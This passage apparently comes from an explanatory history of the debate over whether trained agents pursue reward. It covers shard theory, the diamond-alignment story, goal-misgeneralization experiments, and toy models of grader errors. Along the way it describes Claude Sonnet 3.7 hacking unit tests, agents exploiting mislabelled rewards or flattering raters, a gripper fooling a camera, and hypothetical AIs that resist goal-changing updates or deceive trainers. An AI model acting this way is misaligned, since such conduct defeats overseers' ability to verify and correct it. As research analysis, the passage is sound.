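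Järviniemi later retracted his review. When another user asked why, he said he had felt insecure about not knowing the details of the reinforcement learning algorithms in use, and had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. He now thought the retraction was an overreaction and probably a mistake, so he undid it. He still thought the basic point, that it isn't tautologically true that a system will optimize for reward, was true and worth saying explicitly.

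When he reinstated the review, he added that he wished he had been more explicit that reward-seeking is "totally compatible" with the essay, because a casual reader of his review could conclude that it was unlikely. He thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely, and gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025 that hacked the unit tests meant to check its code. (Hacking tests is specification gaming, which doesn't by itself show that a model seeks reward.) He was uncertain how strategic such behaviour would become.

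Another critic, a LessWrong commenter, called the essay "a misfire" from which everyone takes away the opposite of what they should. In this commenter's view, Turner's claims apply only to an irrelevant class of algorithms, and a planning agent, or a language model that has learned from human text to imitate one, will optimize for reward if it is smart and knowledgeable enough. The discussion under *When is reward ever the optimization target* (October 2024) includes a similar argument about the algorithms Turner did have in mind, that PPO can train a network into a planner that optimizes reward if the network is flexible enough to implement one and the conditions are right. Shah had commented that this is basic reinforcement learning.

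Turner called the essay the most important thing he had written in 2022, but he wished he had stated its lessons more plainly and used less of his own group's terminology. He had also become less attached to its advice to work out which drives training will produce and make sure none of them is aimed at bad things such as reward. He now expected the most influential AI systems to be language models with tools and supporting software, and he didn't expect the models themselves to be agents in the relevant sense.

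## Late 2022 to 2024: whether a gap between reward and learned goals is bad news

If trained systems don't adopt reward as their goal, designers still have to give them some goal, and the gap between reward and learned goals could make that harder or easier. Turner and Pope argued that the gap could make it easier. Their main evidence was people, who learn partly from reward signals in the brain and yet come to care about friends, children and countries. They developed the argument with colleagues in the essay series *Shard Theory* (2022), which also includes *Reward is not the optimization target*.

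### How shards form

In *The shard theory of human values* (September 2022), Pope and Turner treat a value as a *shard*, an influence on a person's decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. In one example, a baby tastes juice, and the sugar triggers a reward in its brain. The reward strengthens whatever led up to the juice, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view, and the resulting shard is at first little more than a reflex.

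The brain also learns to predict what it will see and hear next, which requires no reward. The child forms an idea of juice and of where the family keeps it. Later rewards connect the reflex to that idea, and the child starts to look for juice that it can't see. The same process can produce social values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke.

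When several shards are active, Pope and Turner describe them as "bidding" for and against plans. A reader pointed out that neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a primitive fish, similarly. Regions of its brain propose actions such as fleeing or tracking prey, each with a strength that depends on the circumstances, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest one through. The similarity makes the theory more plausible but less original. One reviewer on LessWrong thought almost none of its true claims were new and most were already in the literature on predictive processing, the theory that brains work mainly by predicting their inputs.

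Turner also argued that genes can't attach a reward directly to a concept like "family" or "death." A gene can build a circuit that detects sugar, but each brain learns its concepts for itself, so genes can't specify where in the brain a concept will form. If that is right, love of one's family must come from crude rewards combined with learning, and crude rewards from an engineer might also produce values better than the rewards themselves.

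### People as evidence

Turner stated the conclusion most sharply in December 2022, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts out of loyalty, not to set off his brain's reward circuits. In the terms of 2019, that loyalty is an inner alignment failure. Turner thinks the same is true of altruism and love of family, and infers that human-compatible values have only ever arisen through such failures. In a passage that Turner quotes, Pope concludes that researchers should find out which failures produce which values and bring about a good one, instead of trying to prevent them all.

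Turner estimated that this evidence counts "around a bit or so" against the plan of matching an agent's goal to its reward. One bit halves the odds, so someone who gave that plan an 80% chance of being the right approach would lower it to 67%. This is much weaker than the essay's rhetoric suggests, and there are reasons to think even one bit is an overestimate.

The example of the soldier depends on what counts as his reward. Turner concedes in a note that people learn to find things rewarding when they accompany other rewards. For example, he grew fond of geese after he and his girlfriend played a video game about a goose. If thoughts of friends have become rewarding in the same way, it is harder to tell whether a person pursues friends or the rewards that come with them.

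His other example supports the opposite view at least as well. Doctors had given a woman a brain electrode and a button to relieve her chronic pain, and she discovered that the stimulation was also erotic. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger that adjusted the current. Turner uses the case to show that the brain's reward signal would be a terrible thing to maximize. But once the signal was in reach, she did come to pursue it, or something close to it, and her care for her family didn't prevent that. Turner might reply that she hadn't known what the button would do, and that people who do know generally stay away.

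People also judge human values by human values, and any species whose goals drifted away from its rewards would approve of the goals it ended up with. Nobody chose human values in advance, whereas an engineer has a target before training starts. The human case therefore shows that a gap between reward and learned goals can produce goals that people like, but it gives little evidence of how often a gap would produce the goals an engineer chose.

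### Genes, society and evolution

A critic of the genetic argument observed that twin studies find political attitudes heritable, although nobody thinks the brain has a hardwired concept of a party. The critic concluded that genes must shape values somehow. Turner answered that mathematical ability is probably heritable too without being hardwired, since genes can influence how fast a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect.

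That answers the objection that genes specify values directly, but not a more modest version of it. Another reader suggested that the theory implies human values come from a general learning algorithm plus some evolved nudges towards friendship, food when hungry and the avoidance of disgusting things. One of the theory's proponents accepted the summary. Natural selection chose those nudges over millions of years, and an AI would have neither the nudges nor a human brain's way of learning unless engineers found substitutes. The optimistic inference needs those substitutes to work about as well. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) checked the theory against psychology and neuroscience. It found that the theory's emphasis on context resembled conditioning, but that the theory didn't deal with top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local than the theory supposes.

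Another objection was that people cooperate because they live among others of similar power who punish them when they don't. A much more powerful system wouldn't receive that feedback. Proponents replied that engineers choose what to reinforce, which gives them an advantage no human society has over its members. But engineers can reinforce only what they notice. In one well-known case, a simulated gripper learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. Turner answered that people also learn from feedback that others can fool, so any argument that such training must fail has to explain why it doesn't fail in people. That demand is fair, and the evolved nudges may be part of the explanation.

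The usual counterexample to optimism is evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced creatures who use contraception. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, from the same series, Pope argued that a person's learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. He used the point again in March 2023, in a long reply to an interview in which Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone would die. When Pope appeared on AXRP that June, Filan introduced shard theory as focusing on what AI training and learning within a lifetime have in common.

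The comparison with evolution remains relevant even if one accepts this. Evolution shaped people's values indirectly, by selecting a reward system and a way of learning, much as an engineer writes a reward function and picks an algorithm. On this view, people who love their children and use contraception are not what evolution, as the designer, was selecting for. But engineers have a little foresight and can look a little way inside the systems they train, while evolution could do neither with brains. How much the example should worry engineers depends mostly on how well they can see inside those systems.

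### Why a perfect reward might be unnecessary

The December essay is mainly an attack on a two-step plan that Paul Christiano had described on AXRP. The plan is to find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has adopted that objective and pursues nothing else.

Turner thinks the second step would create the danger that the first step has to guard against. Suppose the objective is a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent that has fully adopted this objective aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so it will look for plans that fool the grader. Turner was 95% confident that inputs unrelated to what the designers meant to grade can fool any such objective. He compares this approach to building a machine that only wants to make toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

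In an appendix, Turner argues that a powerful enough agent can't safely maximize the score from any physical device. However reliably the device gives high scores for good behaviour, the agent can score higher by altering it. Penalties for tampering don't solve this. Good behaviour that earns 0.9 on each of 1,000 steps totals 900, but an agent that takes a penalty of 10 on the first step and then fixes the display at 1 gets 989. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had reached a similar result with their box and camera. They concluded that advanced agents are dangerous, whereas Turner concludes that nobody should try to make an agent want the score.

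He also returns to reward shaping, his earlier evidence that a reward can teach a goal without representing it. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Rewards therefore matter most early on, because a very capable AI could stop its own updates if it disliked them. So nobody needs a reward function that correctly scores a superintelligence's plans.

Turner doesn't apply this everywhere. For chess, he is happy to reward wins and ignore what each update does, because the rules define winning exactly. He also agrees that rewarding good behaviour and penalizing bad behaviour is generally better than the reverse. So both sides agree that reward functions matter, but they disagree about whether the reward must still be right in situations far beyond anything the designers can check.

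As an alternative to a perfect reward, Turner proposes an agent with many values. He argues that an agent that cares about both people and paperclips will choose plans that serve both, just as someone who likes apples and bananas can buy both on one trip. The designers then need only some of the agent's values to be good, though he acknowledges that values below some threshold of strength would have no influence.

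The essay convinced some readers that the old plan was bad, but not that this was good news. One commenter agreed that perfect grading is unnatural and that training doesn't directly set an AI's goals, but thought this meant "even less control" over the result. Turner had included a version of this objection in the essay's dialogue, where an imagined opponent says that engineers control reward functions much better than they control learned values. Turner admits this, but thinks that precise control over the wrong quantity isn't very useful. His position therefore depends on engineers learning to predict which rewards produce which values, and he calls this the bottleneck.

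### The diamond story

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022) had sketched what such training might look like. Turner chose an AI that makes lots of diamonds because diamonds are easier to define than human values. The AI in the story kills everyone, which Turner allows because he is only testing whether training can instill a chosen goal. He made up the details and didn't expect advanced AI to arrive this way.

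The training has three stages. A large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then imitates recordings of people doing tasks, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Finally, engineers use a policy gradient method to reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, so that no simpler feature fits the rewards as well. The network doesn't yet know that anyone is training it, so it can't pretend to want diamonds.

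The tasks then get harder, from walking across a room to solving mazes and winning at chess, and each ends next to a diamond. Every task strengthens the AI's drive for diamonds, while only the mazes strengthen its drive to solve mazes. By the time the AI understands its own training, it wants diamonds and avoids updates that would change what it wants. Its drives eventually settle into a stable compromise in which the drive for diamonds dominates, alongside weaker drives for power, games, human approval and reward.

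This is the lamp argument from the ten-task example with a diamond in the lamp's place. It has the same weakness, because reward also accompanies every success. The order of events favours diamonds. Suppose the two-weight agent learns to choose diamonds before it can see any lamp, and stops at 95% accuracy with a diamond weight of about 2.94. Now a lamp lights on whichever object will earn the reward, and training continues to 99%. Both weights rise by 0.83, so the gap between them stays at 2.94. The agent will then choose an unlit diamond over a lit sapphire 95% of the time. If the lamp had been visible from the start, it would choose between them at random.

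### Mislabelled diamonds

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that most of the story's pieces were basically right but that it had a fatal flaw in assuming that the people or programs giving out rewards never make mistakes. If they do make mistakes, a drive for "whatever the labellers accept" will match the rewards better than a drive for diamonds, and training will strengthen the first drive more.

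The same small agent shows how this could happen. Suppose that in one trial out of 50 the labellers mistake a piece of glass for a diamond, so the glass is lit and the real diamond beside it is not. The agent picks the glass in only 5% of these cases, or about once per 1,000 trials. But the first time it does, the reward raises the lamp's weight by 0.95 and lowers the diamond's by the same amount. The agent then picks the glass in 26% of such cases, and in 61% after picking it a second time, so a head start delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it.

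Pope replied that real networks would find the lamp much harder to learn. He argued that people don't usually pursue the activity of their reward circuits, which they discovered only by studying neuroscience, and that networks often memorize exceptions without working out the hidden process that caused them. Wentworth partly accepted this, but said that labellers also make simple errors, which a network could exploit without modelling the labellers, as had happened with the gripper in front of the camera.

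Pope then said that training would produce a collection of drives aimed at somewhat different ideas of a diamond, and that the agent might merely prefer polished stones to rough slabs. Wentworth doubted this would help. He argued that drives that exploit the errors would gain weight quickly, and that if all the drives are imperfect in related ways, one extreme plan could satisfy all of them without producing what the designers wanted. Turner answered that an agent wouldn't look for such plans because it could foresee that they don't lead to diamonds, just as a person who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for the daydream that feels most like being with them.

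Neither side could settle this by argument. Turner's answer works if the drive for diamonds already controls the agent's behavior when the agent becomes able to plan, but Wentworth objects that it won't. The small agent's behavior suggests that the number of mistakes matters less than how long training continues after the lamp appears. Turner's story deals with this continued training by letting the AI take control of its own updates, which would be catastrophic if the AI had a bad goal.

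Wentworth also noticed that rewarding the AI for approaching diamonds gives it no reason to make any, and might even lead it to dislike diamonds that are far away. He proposed rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings instead. He found these problems by the old method of assuming that the agent will pursue whatever generates its reward and checking whether that is what one wants. He thought the assumption was often useful even if it sometimes leads to wrong conclusions, and his list is a good example of its use.

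### Many goals for the same behaviour

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group pessimistic about alignment, objected to the diamond plan in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He thought training that stayed focused on diamonds would never teach the system to think. He also expected the system to develop drives for glittering things, for stones cut in particular ways, and for being near diamonds rather than for diamonds existing. Turner replied by asking why these drives would form "rather than" the drive for diamonds, instead of alongside it. He agreed that the right drive might fail to form, and called this a main way the story could go wrong.

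*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, which Soares published in April 2023, distinguishes two failures that look the same in training, where both AIs act as though they care about human happiness. The first AI has a concept of happiness that differs from the human one in extreme cases. The second AI's behavior comes not from a concept of happiness but from several unrelated drives, which happened to produce kindness during training and stop doing so when the AI's abilities or surroundings change.

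Shard theory predicts something like the second AI, since it holds that systems acquire many drives and that none corresponds exactly to the reward. Turner finds this reassuring because one good drive among many may be enough. Soares finds it alarming because good behaviour in training may not involve a good drive at all. An engineer who watches only behaviour can't distinguish the two cases. The engineer in Turner's story is supposed to use tools to inspect the network's internal concepts early in training, while the system is still too simple to hide anything. The optimistic inference therefore depends partly on those tools working.

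In February 2024 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who had given feedback on the December essay, joined Pope in attacking a related argument, that training will probably find a deceptive goal because many more goals would lead a system to deceive its trainers than to be honest. Belrose and Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. A task with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs. If a network trains on 100 of them, 2^924 rules agree with the training data, and only one is right about all the other inputs. Networks often do well on new inputs anyway, because training doesn't pick rules at random.

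The objection is good, and it removes a reason to expect the worst. It doesn't justify optimism, though, because the bias that makes networks learn general rules could equally favour a simple rule such as "do what the labellers accept".

### Whether good drives last

A drive that is good when it forms can still disappear when the agent reflects on itself. Turner uses himself as an example. If he has an urge to avoid spiders but on reflection finds them interesting, he might go to therapy to get rid of the urge. He doesn't want an AI to get rid of its concern for people in the same way. The drives that survive reflection would presumably be those that are active in many situations and connected to planning, which is why the diamond story involves diamonds in every task. The AI in that story also has a drive for power, which fits the same description.

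Another commenter liked the story but thought it left a step unexplained. Before shard theory, people pictured an AI that starts as a bundle of simple habits and ends as a rational agent, without knowing how it gets from one to the other. In the diamond story, individual drives start as habits and end up negotiating with one another, and the commenter thought the same question now applied to each drive. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He also listed as an open problem what happens when an AI's picture of itself changes. For instance, if it learns that it is a program running on many servers and not a robot, its drive to be near diamonds might no longer refer to anything.

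One commenter had a more basic doubt about whether early drives matter as much as the story requires. In very large networks, the commenter argued, each update changes the weights only slightly, so the order of training may matter less, and the network may hold many possible explanations of its rewards at once. If so, the diamond drive's early lead would matter little. The commenter also found it "too good to be true" that the quirks of gradient descent should be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true doesn't make something false, and that effective learning algorithms might well share useful properties with people.

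### What the 2019 authors had allowed

Mikulik thought the gap might be useful before Turner did, and had already called rewards levers in *Utility ≠ Reward*. Hubinger went further. In a passage that Turner quotes, he wrote that "our biggest mistake" with the terms inner and outer alignment was tying them to a single method, in which designers first find a loss function that matches what they want and then train a model to optimize it.

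Hubinger and Turner were close on one definition. Hubinger privately defined an outer-aligned reward as one that describes the goal the designers want the model to have. Turner imagined a trainer who watches an AI through a window and presses a button whenever it reaches a gold coin. A clever AI could fool the trainer by faking the view, but if training still produces an AI that only wants gold coins, the reward meets Hubinger's definition. Turner thought this was compatible with some shard theory stories. Hubinger still expected the trainer to need more data, for example to rule out silver coins, so they differed mainly about how careful the rewards have to be.

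*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* raises a different problem for the old plan. It argues that a learned objective can never agree with the base objective in the sense the 2019 paper requires. Christiano had admitted something similar on AXRP. The first step of his plan ranks whole systems, and in the second he hopes that a system will adopt that ranking "or some reflection of" it. But a network couldn't use an objective that scores networks to choose between two doors. This supports Turner's complaint about types, though the post says that its observations have little consequence for solving alignment.

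In 2022, shard theory added the proposal that the gap is the natural route to good values, along with a detailed account of how to use it. The weaker claim, that a gap *can* help, is secure, since the agent that learned to seek doors from a mistaken reward for redness is an example. Turner often claims no more than this. When he discussed rewarding an AI whenever it makes the trainer smile, he wrote only that it was "not at all clear" to him that the idea was doomed.

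Belrose made a stronger claim in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), that the gap will probably help. She argued that the brain's reward system is a crude way of adjusting an animal's wiring, with signals that are easy to trick and simple enough for genes to encode, yet it reliably gives people empathy, parental feeling and a desire for revenge. Engineers should be able to do at least as well, she argued, because they have a better tool in gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in a network. But few engineers would want to instill a desire for revenge. Many other animals also have reward systems and eat their young, so the reliability she describes may depend on people having nearly the same genes.

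Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (December 2022) broke the view into claims that a reader can accept separately. This is the sensible way to treat it, because someone can accept its account of how rewards shape a network and still be pessimistic about the results. To argue that training will probably produce the goals engineers want, and not just that it can, someone would have to show that engineers can choose a goal, predict which rewards will produce it, and check that it formed. Turner set himself a deadline for part of this in December 2022, writing that he would become more pessimistic if, within about a year, he had no experimentally verified insights made possible by thinking of reward as a chisel.

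## 2021 to 2024: where the two accounts predict different behaviour

When Turner set himself that deadline, other researchers had already run experiments on what trained agents pursue. These experiments don't do much to settle the dispute, because they test for *goal misgeneralization*, which both accounts allow. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns to pursue something that only accompanied reward in training, and continues to pursue it competently after the two stop occurring together.

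### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using PPO on simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent faced new levels with the coin in random places. It still navigated them well, but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

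Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), scored the game differently and found that an agent that can't see the coin gets it 55.50% of the time. The standard agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In the original experiment, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably.

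The other games tested different kinds of proxy. In a maze where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, the researchers tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line was in the way. This resembles the red-door example, but with a real network. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which is displayed in a corner of the screen.

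PPO trains two components, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward, which the algorithm uses to judge the actor's choices. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic rated the position just before the wall highest, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 trials where it got that far. The two components had learned different proxies from the same reward function, and neither was the coin. Byrnes's picture, in which an agent wants whatever its value function currently rates highly, therefore doesn't fit this agent, because its actor doesn't use the critic when choosing actions.

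### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a wider range of systems. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training an expert bot often showed it the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

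This experiment comes closest of these to testing Turner's empirical claim, because the agent received its past reward as an input. An agent that wanted high reward would have stopped following the bot once its reward began to fall. But the bot had always been right in training, so the agent had little reason to learn to use that input. The result shows that an agent can see its reward and still not pursue it, but it doesn't show what happens when pursuing reward would have earned the agent more of it during training.

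Another agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple it collected while avoiding monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. During training it had eaten some apples and had never earned a reward for picking up a shield, so it had evidence that the goal was to collect apples rather than shields. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

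A third agent chopped trees in a world that never reset, and it kept learning throughout. The trees grew back faster when more were left. Once the agent became good at chopping, it usually cleared the forest, earned almost nothing for a long time, and then learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, neither the forest nor the agent's reward ever recovered. Later training can therefore correct an early habit only if the agent can still reach the experiences that would correct it. Much of Turner's disagreement with Christiano depends on that condition.

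These experiments can't decide between Turner's account and the 2019 one. Nearly all the candidate goals were features of the game, such as the coin and the end of the level, and the CoinRun agent had no way to observe its reward. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal without running any search inside its network. Shah and colleagues add that their framework doesn't predict whether training will produce the intended goal, only that both outcomes are possible. They also produced the effect without reinforcement learning, by showing Gopher, a language model, ten example arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for two unknown quantities. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it then asked "What's 6?" before answering.

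### Christiano's selection argument

In his comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano made a prediction that differs from Turner's. He compared a policy of trying to complete the task with a policy of "select actions that I expect would lead to reward". He argued that if the agent understands the world well, the second policy will tend to earn more reward, so he usually expects gradient descent to favour it over time. It has this advantage only where the two policies act differently, but Christiano thought they would differ in practice unless the designers took extraordinary care to make the reward signal perfect. Cotra's argument about playing the training game relies on the same advantage.

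In the earlier example, where the grader marks 2 tasks in 100 wrongly, selection favours the agent that can predict the grader. Whether training finds such an agent depends on the updates, and a model with two weights is enough to work this out. The agent scores each action as w_task (if the action does the task) plus w_reward (if the agent can see that the action will be rewarded), and chooses by softmax as before. In 49 episodes out of 50, the grader is right, so the correct action has both features and both weights rise together. In the remaining episode, the grader gives a shortcut a reward of 1 and the real task a reward of 0.

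Suppose early training has left the weights at (2, 0). The agent then takes the shortcut in 12% of misgraded episodes. The first rewarded shortcut moves the weights to about (1.12, 0.88), which raises the probability of taking it again to 44%. A second moves them to (0.56, 1.44) and raises the probability to 71%. Reaching this point takes about 11 misgraded episodes on average. After that, if the agent has to choose between an action that does the task and one that gets the reward, it usually chooses the one that gets the reward.

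From (6, 0) the outcome is the same, but the agent takes its first shortcut only after about 400 misgraded episodes, or 20,000 episodes in total. The second shortcut takes about 56 more misgraded episodes, the third about 9 and the fourth about 2, after which the agent takes the shortcut 70% of the time. Each extra point of head start multiplies the wait for the first shortcut by about 2.7, so from (12, 0) the agent would need about 160,000 misgraded episodes, or 8 million in total. Christiano is right about the direction in which training pushes this agent, but Turner can be right about how the agent behaves when training stops, since that may happen before the first shortcut.

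### The reply from incomplete exploration

Turner replied that rewards can only reinforce what an agent actually does. Byrnes developed this into an account of how a drive for the task could last. In the first few examples an agent meets, reward and the task go together, so it may come to like the task, the reward, or both, and Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. If it comes to like the task, then by the time it is smart enough to understand its situation, it can deliberately avoid cases where the two no longer go together. It then never has the experiences that would teach it to prefer reward, so the advantage Christiano described never takes effect.

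The agent has to avoid the misgraded episodes altogether, as Byrnes described, and not only the shortcut. Most implementations subtract a baseline from the reward. If the baseline is 1, about the average across all episodes, then doing the real task in a misgraded episode counts as −1, and the update pushes the agent away from the task and towards the shortcut, its only alternative. Starting from weights of (6, 0), about 200 misgraded episodes close the gap between the weights even if the agent never takes the shortcut. (A baseline that had learned to expect 0 in those episodes would remove the effect.) To avoid these episodes, the agent must recognise them in advance and be free to decline them.

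Another commenter distinguished two ways reward can differ from what the designers want. If the only way to get undeserved reward is to seize control of the whole system, an agent can plausibly avoid it forever. But if an agent learns from human ratings, it may be able to do slightly better in almost every episode by working out what the rater will like. Suppose an honest answer always scores 1 and a flattering answer always scores 1.1. The average push towards flattery is then a tenth as strong as the push in a misgraded episode, but it comes 50 times as often, so the weights move five times as fast. An agent can't avoid these episodes and still do its job. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but replied that they might not be. For example, regularization, which penalizes some networks more than others during training, could favour a policy that earns slightly less.

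Turner also argued that a network needs some representation of exits and walls to learn to turn right when the exit is on the right, but not when there is a wall there. Nothing comparable, he said, forces it to represent the place in a computer's memory where the reward number is stored. Christiano asked why, on this reasoning, Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, an early large language model, represents the meanings of words and not just which words tend to occur together. Turner replied that language models train on exact gradients towards the right output, whereas reinforcement learning gives no such guidance. He later credited considerations like this one for his correction about "computations" in November 2022.

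Turner's point about computer memory is correct, but Christiano's argument doesn't require the agent to know where its reward is stored. It works if the agent can predict what the grader will accept. The grader is often a person or a program whose tendencies show up in the agent's inputs. An agent that prefers an accepted answer to a correct one would meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer even without that knowledge.

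### Raspberries and blueberries

Turner gave Christiano the example of an agent that earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry in training and came to want raspberries. It now faces a maze with a blueberry at the end, worth a reward of 100. If the agent understands its training, it can foresee that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, which would mean fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze.

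A reader pointed out that *Risks from Learned Optimization* seems to predict the opposite: a raspberry-lover that understands its training takes the blueberry, because training does not push an agent to change its goal if it already earns full reward. The predictions do differ, and Byrnes explained this by the kind of training each side had in mind. In the 2019 paper, updates mostly come at the end of each episode, which works a little like evolution. If you have a gene for liking raspberries and want lots of raspberries eaten in the future, you should have many children, who will tend to carry the gene. Byrnes was imagining an agent that plans and learns continuously, as a person does within a lifetime. Such an agent should avoid experiences that would change its tastes.

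Under a plain policy gradient, an agent can preserve its goals either by almost always taking the blueberry or by never taking it. With a learning rate of 1, the update after taking the blueberry is at most 100 times the probability that the agent would have done something else. An agent that already takes it 99.9% of the time changes its weights by at most 0.1, and an agent that never takes it gets no update from it. But an agent that takes it half the time gets an update of up to 50, so training changes its goals.

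One commenter suggested, not very seriously, that trainers could use this difference by mixing the two kinds of training, labelling each episode with its kind, and checking whether the policy earned more reward in one kind than the other. If it consistently did, it would be reasoning about its own training.

### The predictions side by side

The table below shows what each side expects in five situations. In the comments on the essay, Christiano wrote only about the advantage of pursuing reward, so most of his column extends that argument to cases he didn't discuss.

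| Situation | Hubinger and colleagues | Turner and Byrnes | Christiano's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must choose between the task without reward and the reward without the task | No prediction | It chooses the task, or something that went with the task | It chooses the reward, if the two came apart often enough in training |
| The agent can seize the source of its reward | No prediction | It leaves the source alone, unless it reached it by accident early on or needs it to stop further training | It seizes the source if it expects more reward that way |
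| The agent learns the task long before it can recognise signs of reward | An agent that understands its training before training has changed its goal is more likely to deceive | The early drive keeps its lead | The early drive only delays the change |
| Further training would change the agent's goal | It earns full reward until the threat has passed, if it meets the conditions for deception | It avoids the experiences that would change it | No prediction |
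| Graders make mistakes | No prediction | Little effect, if the drive for the task came first and the agent can avoid the mistakes | Mistakes decide the outcome, given enough training |

The 2019 account makes no prediction in the rows about the forced choice, the reward source and graders' mistakes, which all concern the reward signal itself. "Risks from Learned Optimization" allows that a system might end up pursuing the base objective, a proxy or something unrelated, so any choice between task and reward is consistent with it. The paper also takes the training objective as given and doesn't consider what a system would learn from occasional errors in it. Van Merwijk's later remark about wireheading would fill in the row about seizing the reward source, but it isn't in the paper.

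The definite predictions that Hubinger and colleagues do make are harder to test against Turner's, because they concern agents that understand their own training, and none of the game-playing agents did.

### Agents that plan

The table assumes that an agent's training determines what it wants, whatever algorithm the designers used. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought this was the essay's central mistake. He argued that Turner's claims apply only to a "narrow (and largely obsolete) class of RL agents", and that Turner had conceded this. In his view, reward is the optimization target for both humans and language models. If he is right, Turner's column describes agents that few people will build.

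One commenter objected that the agent in Turner's blueberry example was a strange combination, because it could predict how future rewards would change it but didn't use that ability to get more reward. The commenter argued that any sensible planner would go for the blueberry, and that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its game and plans with it, would do so if tested. Another reader replied that planners also rely on a learned value function to judge positions they haven't searched to the end, and that this function can differ from the reward. The first commenter agreed that it can, but saw no evidence that it often does.

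Suppose the blueberry is five steps away and a raspberry is next to the agent. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the blueberry is worth about 59 and the raspberry about 1. A planner that looks five steps ahead and adds up predicted rewards goes for the blueberry, but only if its model predicts a reward for a fruit it has never tried. A planner that looks two steps ahead, then uses a value function trained only on raspberries, predicts little value in the maze and takes the raspberry. What a model-based agent does therefore depends on how much of its planning uses predicted reward, how far ahead it plans, and how well its predictions extend to things it hasn't experienced.

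Gwern's objection is strongest for systems that search far ahead with an accurate model of their reward. It may not apply to most of the agents that matter, because a planner may plan mostly for things other than reward.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* made a testable prediction that a maze agent trained with Dreamer would look more like a maximizer of its reward function than the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. Dreamer agents learn a model of their world and use it to improve their policy. Dreamer's developers had worked hard to build a method that produces maximizers, whereas Langosco's team only needed policies good enough to study. Turner replied that, as far as he could recall, he had concluded that this kind of pressure from researchers was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. He also said he might take up a bet.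 A commenter who shared the post's view offered even odds that a Dreamer agent would get the cheese more than 90% of the time, and put the chance of more than 99% at 20%.

An agent that finds the cheese wherever it is placed has learned to seek cheese. But because reaching the cheese also earns the reward, the test can't show whether the agent would pursue reward without the cheese, so even a perfect score would not have settled the argument about reward.

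### A maze network from the inside

Turner's team looked more closely at one of the original maze networks, which had 3.5 million weights and had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region. Before the team published its findings, Turner invited readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which he wrote as TurnTrout. The team members had already written down their own predictions to guard against hindsight bias, and Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

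One question tested the two accounts against each other fairly directly. Readers had to assign probabilities to the network having a "single mesa objective" that it plans over, having several goals that depend on context, or being something weirder than either. One reader gave 0.5% to the single objective and 99% to something weirder. Another said a single objective would be surprising, and mostly expected several goals or something stranger. Finding several goals would therefore hardly count against anyone, since few people had predicted otherwise for a network of this size.

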